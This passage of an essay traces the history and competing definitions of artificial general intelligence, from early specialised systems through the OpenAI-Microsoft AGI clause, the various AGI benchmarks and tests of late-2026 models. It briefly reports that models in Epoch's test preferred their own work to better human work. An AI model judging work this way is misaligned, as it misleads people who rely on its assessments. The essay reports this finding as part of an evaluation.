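Chess, object recognition, CAPTCHAs and driving all support the view that specialised systems were enough. People who called vision AI-complete can fairly reply that they never meant sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, but their claim has little content if it applies only to whatever machines can't do yet.

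This reading fails for conversation. In sixty years, no specialised chatbot could stand up to a direct comparison with a person, and then general models did so with about a page of instructions. Translation is less clear. Specialised systems got close, but human translations stayed ahead until language models took over. Those models were also much bigger and had learned from far more text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their being general.

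### Did one kind of model solve them together?

Mueller's claim that solving one AI problem would solve the others turned out to be a little bit true. Language models of the same basic type resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas, translate, pass a Turing test and describe pictures, without a separate program for each. In 1990, most of the field had divided these tasks among separate specialities, mistakenly expecting them to need different approaches.

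But the tasks weren't solved at the same time. A language model reached 90 percent on Winograd schemas in 2019, but its makers could not have used it to win a translation contest or hold a five-minute conversation. Machines surpassed people at those tasks five or six years later, after much more work. If the tasks had been equivalent in the way that NP-complete problems are, solving the first would have made the others easy to solve.

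Another explanation for why one type of model does them all is that the tasks may simply share a method and a supply of data. Translating, working out what pronouns refer to and holding a conversation all involve text, and people have written an enormous amount of it for a model to learn from. Driving fits this explanation well, since it isn't a text task and Waymo solved most of it separately.

### Are the rare cases what remains?

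The third possibility is that researchers solved the common cases of each task, and that the rare cases still need the general understanding people originally thought the tasks required. This would be Bar-Hillel's 80 percent fallacy on a larger scale.

Driving is the best evidence for it. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles, a car meets a situation its designers never thought of. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet one about every eight years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet twenty a week, and in a power cut the whole fleet would meet one at once. Waymo has remote staff to help with such cases. The cars and staff together are a working example of the human-assisted machine that Shahaf and Amir described, and the number of requests for help per thousand miles would be a good measure of how much of the task is left.

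The evidence from the other tasks is weaker than it looks. The translation organisers looked for texts that would be difficult for machines, and people still weren't in the top group for nine of the fifteen language pairs. Those texts may have been difficult for everyone. The five-legged dog hardly shows a lack of general knowledge, because the models got it wrong by relying on the general knowledge that dogs have four legs. They needed to examine the picture more carefully, which a much simpler program could have done.

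This reading is also too easy to defend, because its defenders can point to new rare cases whenever machines learn to handle the old ones. Winograd schemas were once the rare cases, chosen because simple methods failed on them. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to choose the difficult cases in advance and give them to people as well. For conversation, Jones and Bergen suggest how one might start, with tests that last an hour or more and interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology and are rewarded for getting the answer right. Those interrogators would have both the time and the incentive to ask about tax law, a chess position and a joke in the same sitting.

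## How did the general goal return, and has it been reached?

A few researchers took up human-level AI again in the mid-2000s, when most of the field still avoided the subject. DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies set up to build it, later attracted far more money than any defence agency had spent on AI. As of December 2026, the best general models meet some published definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Whether they meet a definition depends largely on whether it is based on how well a model handles problems it is given or on whether the model can take over a person's work.

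### From Bethesda to London

In May 2006 Ben Goertzel, who was about to publish the book that gave AGI its name, held a small workshop on the subject in Bethesda, Maryland. The first full conference, at the University of Memphis in March 2008, began a regular series. Many speakers presented cognitive architectures, designs that combine separate parts for memory, reasoning and learning in one program, as Soar does. The meetings gave people with an unfashionable goal somewhere to publish. They led to no human-level system, and few attendees expected one to come from training a network to predict text.

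Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Legg later recalled that people at the time thought anyone who talked about general AI was eccentric at best.

DeepMind's first well-known program played Atari video games, and its design closely followed Legg and Hutter's description of an agent. The program received the screen image as its observation and changes in the score as its reward, without being given the rules. DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature* in 2015. Using the same design and settings for every game, the program reached more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. The method was general, but it produced 49 specialised networks, each trained from scratch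 on one game and able to play only that game.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders described the AI of the day as impressive but narrow in their announcement, and said they expected it eventually to match people at virtually every intellectual task. The Dartmouth proposal had stated the same goal less plainly.

### One model for many tasks

The general systems came from training models to predict the next piece of a text. This task looks narrow, but a model has to learn many other things to do it well. Completing "The capital of France is" requires geography, completing "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic, and predicting the last page of a detective story may require knowing who had the key.

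OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, showed the first signs of this. OpenAI could get it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, because on the web those letters ("too long; didn't read") usually come before a summary. Nobody had trained the model to summarise, and the summaries were poor, hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020. A user could type a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, and the model would usually continue the pattern. The examples were only part of the input text and did not change the model's parameters. Until then, giving a system a new task had usually meant more training or new hand-written rules.

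Later models also learned from people's ratings of their answers, and by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, talking about general AI was no longer eccentric.

### Did the specialised decades delay it?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the field lost time, though they object to the neglect of neural networks, not to specialisation as such. They describe a "goal lottery", in which luck and incentives decide what researchers pursue. One of their examples is the neglect of neural networks for several decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Single-task contests may also have slowed the field, because they gave no credit for breadth. GLUE, a widely used contest that combined nine language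 tasks in one score, appeared only in 2018. Within about a year models had passed its estimate of human performance, so perhaps researchers could have achieved some breadth earlier if anyone had rewarded it.

Specialised fields produced most of the techniques used in today's more general systems. Speech recognisers and IBM's translation program already used a model of which words are likely to come next. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested it on data from the annual translation contest. Results from the ImageNet contest, in which programs only had to name objects, persuaded most researchers that large neural networks worked.

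Computers were also too slow. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did about 10^12 a second, so it would have needed about ten thousand years. There was also too little digital text. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s couldn't have built GPT-3 even if they had wanted to, so any delay must have come later and was probably years rather than decades.

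The builders of Soar and Cyc never gave up the general goal, but their methods did not lead to language models. More commitment to the goal would therefore not by itself have produced language models sooner. The goal probably did help at the last step. A group that only wanted better translations had little reason to spend millions of dollars on a model that translated worse than existing systems, while OpenAI had a reason to because it was pursuing the general goal.

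### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's employment test but looser, because it requires only "most" work. The charter doesn't specify whether to measure that by occupations, hours or wages, or whether to include physical work such as roofing. Another difficulty is that the standard changes with prices. Once software can translate for almost no money, translation makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, so a machine's ability to translate counts for less.

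Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Paid work is useful evidence of general intelligence because employers' decisions are hard to fake, but that doesn't make it a definition.

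For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether AGI had been reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft through its published versions. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights once AGI existed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely for such a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a test in 2023. Under that test, AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

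Profit is a poor measure of generality. A narrow program could pass a profit test if it sold enough advertisements, and even a machine that could do every human job might fail if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The panel apparently never had anything to verify. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports outright that it is. So after April, an OpenAI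 executive could call a model AGI without Microsoft losing its licence.

### DeepMind's levels

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that people stop looking for a single threshold for AGI. They rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Their general category is for non-physical tasks and includes learning new skills.

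| Level | Performance | Specialised example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% | Deep Blue | None |
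| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

The two scales remove a confusion that had persisted since the 1950s, when people took skill at chess for progress towards general intelligence. Deep Blue is near the top of the scale for performance and at the bottom of the scale for generality. Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do, whether or not anybody employs it, as Nilsson did when he relaxed his test.

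"Levels of AGI" leaves the list of tasks for others to write. A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most of the tasks, so its rating depends on what the list includes. A system that rates as Expert on a list of examination questions may not reach that level if the list also includes tasks such as running a small shop for a year.

### A battery of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists use to organise human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 is AGI.

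| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storing memories matters more than the ten points it cost GPT-5 suggest, so the total does not mean that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so unless other software keeps notes for it, it begins each conversation with no memory of the last. A system with full marks on everything else would score 90 percent but would still start each day of a job with no memory of the days before.

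Giving each ability ten points is a choice, like the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. If one multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, GPT-5 would score zero, because it scores zero on at least one ability. That seems too harsh for a model that can do so much, but it is closer to what an employer would find. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is a reason to look at the separate scores and ignore the total.

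### The argument that it is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Chen and Danks are philosophers, Belkin is a computer scientist, and the fourth contributor is a linguist. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think the conclusion is straightforward once one clears up some confusions and compares people and machines fairly.

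Their first step is to remove requirements that no person meets. General intelligence doesn't demand mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It doesn't have to work the way a human brain does, and it doesn't have to exceed human ability. They then look for evidence of the kind that people accept about each other. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes three tiers:

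- **The Turing-test level** includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **The expert level** includes gold medals at academic olympiads, problems of PhD standard in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **The superhuman level** includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They hold that current models meet the first two tiers, and that nobody denies a person general intelligence for failing the third. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites some of their evidence, including GPT-4.5's 73 percent pass rate in the Turing test, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

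The best part of this argument is its demand for consistency, because many popular objections would also disqualify people, who make things up and fail at unfamiliar tasks. The weak point is the inference from tested abilities to untested ones. We can safely assume that a student who wins an olympiad medal can also remember last week, learn her way around a new office and notice when a dog has five legs. That assumption is safe because human abilities tend to occur together, but a model's abilities may not.

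Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, had made this objection a year earlier. Psychologists can use vocabulary tests to help assess a child's intelligence because vocabulary correlates with other abilities in children. A model's vocabulary doesn't predict its other abilities, because its designers determine that vocabulary. He adds that passing a test doesn't reveal how the test-taker passed, since a method that works only on that test gives the same score as a general one. This is correct, and Winograd schemas had this problem. The objection weakens as tests become more numerous and varied, because a model that passes a thousand unrelated tests is less likely to use a separate trick for each than a method that works on several of them.

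Roitblat's main argument is that people still do the hard part. By his account, they provide a language model's training data, network design, training task and prompt, among other things, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. McCarthy had said something similar about GPS. But people had to give GPS new states, operators and differences for every task, whereas they design and train a language model once and then use it for thousands of tasks. The prompt is the exception, and Roitblat gives a good example. In one comparison between doctors and a model at diagnosis, the researchers had spent considerable time perfecting the model's prompt, so they were partly measuring their own effort.

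Roitblat also predicted that the models could repeat an insight someone had written down but couldn't find a new one. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The insight is that every domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, which makes covering the board impossible. Mathematical results from 2026 have shown that his prediction was wrong.

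### Should researchers aim for it?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as their guiding goal, but they don't address whether it exists. They name six "traps" that the goal makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, since people who use the term rarely mean the same thing by it. The second is bad science, because no result can count against a vague goal. The third is treating a definition as purely technical when it includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and they discuss Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence under this trap.

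The trap most relevant to this history is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings that researchers have given to generality, from the variety of tasks a system can do to its ability to accept problems stated in a general language. A laboratory can promise a general system without choosing among these meanings or asking who needs the system. Nilsson's potential sponsors reasonably asked what his general-purpose robot was for.

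The remaining traps they describe are the goal lottery and the exclusion of other communities and disciplines from choosing goals. They recommend making goals more specific, pursuing several at once, and including more people in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better goal than AGI, but it is at least as vague, and it would be even harder to tell when anyone had achieved it.

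The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. The term covers protein folding, chess, translation and face matching, and she thinks grouping them is part of a sales pitch that began with the Dartmouth proposal. The lack of coherence was a fair description of the field in 1995, but it fits less well now that one model can translate, write code and describe a photograph, although protein folding and the strongest chess programs remain separate.

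Many researchers shared some of these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had published Grosz and Davis's agenda, released a panel report, *Future of AI Research*, that included a survey of 475 people. About 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 percent gave higher priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to the direct pursuit of AGI.

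The models have improved enormously since then, so sceptics who expected in early 2025 that they would stall were wrong. It is harder to say whether the 76 percent were wrong. Part of the improvement came from larger models, and part came from letting models use tools and from much more trial-and-error training on checkable problems, which could be called either scaling or a new approach. The survey's answers also depend on what each respondent meant by AGI, which is the first trap on Blili-Hamelin's list.

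### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The company left users to decide whether the model was AGI, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that it wasn't officially calling it that. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

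Brockman and Huang both had commercial interests, but Astra's results were strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Astra's predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took nearly twice as long.

The result that Brockman boasted about was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the goal by experimenting and then reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it also counts how many actions a player needs. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. In one setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

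Its score depended heavily on how it could remember what it had done:

| Arrangement | What the model keeps between steps | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider's own | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard arrangement, which Astra had not done. It also pointed out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed that the test covers only part of intelligence. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a challenge to Chen and colleagues because they can excuse a model for lacking abilities that many adults also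 lack, but less easily for lacking ones that nearly every child has.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a day's work at Epoch

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. This result belongs in Chen and colleagues' third tier, if any result does. That month the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do the jobs of the group's own staff.

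Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for wanting such a test. People often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with a person. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch instead took tasks that its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the background information and use the tools themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had six models and eleven tasks, and that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the marks.

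In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

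Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff were grading models that might replace them. The models didn't meet the required standard in any speciality, whereas an employee meets it in at least one, even if no single employee could meet it on all eleven tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points within a month.

AI has helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, but it cannot manage a short article that satisfies an editor. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A program can check whether a formal proof is valid, so a model can practise on a vast number of problems and learn from every success, and a team using it can throw away a thousand failed attempts at no risk. Nobody has a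 program that can check whether an article makes the right point. Simon and Newell overlooked much the same distinction in 1958, when they put proofs and sick-leave policies in one class.

Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test long, messy tasks directly, including AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents produced. But reviewers also reject most human papers, and a few papers are weak evidence of a wide gap, let alone a growing one. The group's plan to repeat the test with better models should help. Epoch's findings support the same conclusion. A model that can't recognise work better than its own can't improve a draft by itself, however many drafts it writes.

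Freelance work gives a measure closer to OpenAI's charter. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at first automated 2.5 percent of the projects, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8 percent. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent and says the rise took eight months.) Newer models would probably do better, but reaching "most" such work would still take a very large jump, and the index leaves out all physical work.

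### How the answer changes with the criterion

The following table applies the main criteria to the best systems of late 2026.

| Criterion | Have they met it? |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, for 5 to 15 minutes | Yes, with a persona |
| Chen and colleagues' first two tiers | Yes |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Probably, for tasks that somebody has clearly set out |
| ARC Prize's games | Yes with the provider's memory, no in the standard arrangement |
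| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | Not in 2025, when the best score was 57 |
| OpenAI's charter | No, judging by freelance projects |
| Epoch's standard for employees | No, on any task |
| Nilsson's employment test | No, and it includes dishwashing and roofing |

Most of the criteria that the models meet involve problems whose context is supplied. To meet the criteria they fail, the models would have to find out what matters, keep track of it over days or weeks, and judge when the work is good enough. McCarthy said in the 1990s that people still did this part of the work for their programs. The models now do much of it, which is why the dispute about AGI has become serious, but the Epoch results suggest that people still do it better.

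Either kind of criterion is reasonable, depending on the purpose. A philosopher who wants to know whether a machine can have general intelligence at all should be impressed by the breadth of these models, and has little reason to care whether they can do a job such as roofing. Someone planning a workforce needs the stricter tests. None of the criteria can establish whether the models are strong AI in Searle's sense, because they all measure performance.

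Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a position in between. He counts a system as AGI if it can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI by this definition, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He admits that the definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

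OpenAI's leaders have moved on to what comes after AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. Enforcing such an agreement would require measuring how far a system exceeds people, at which tasks, and compared with which people, and the definitions of AGI have left those questions open.
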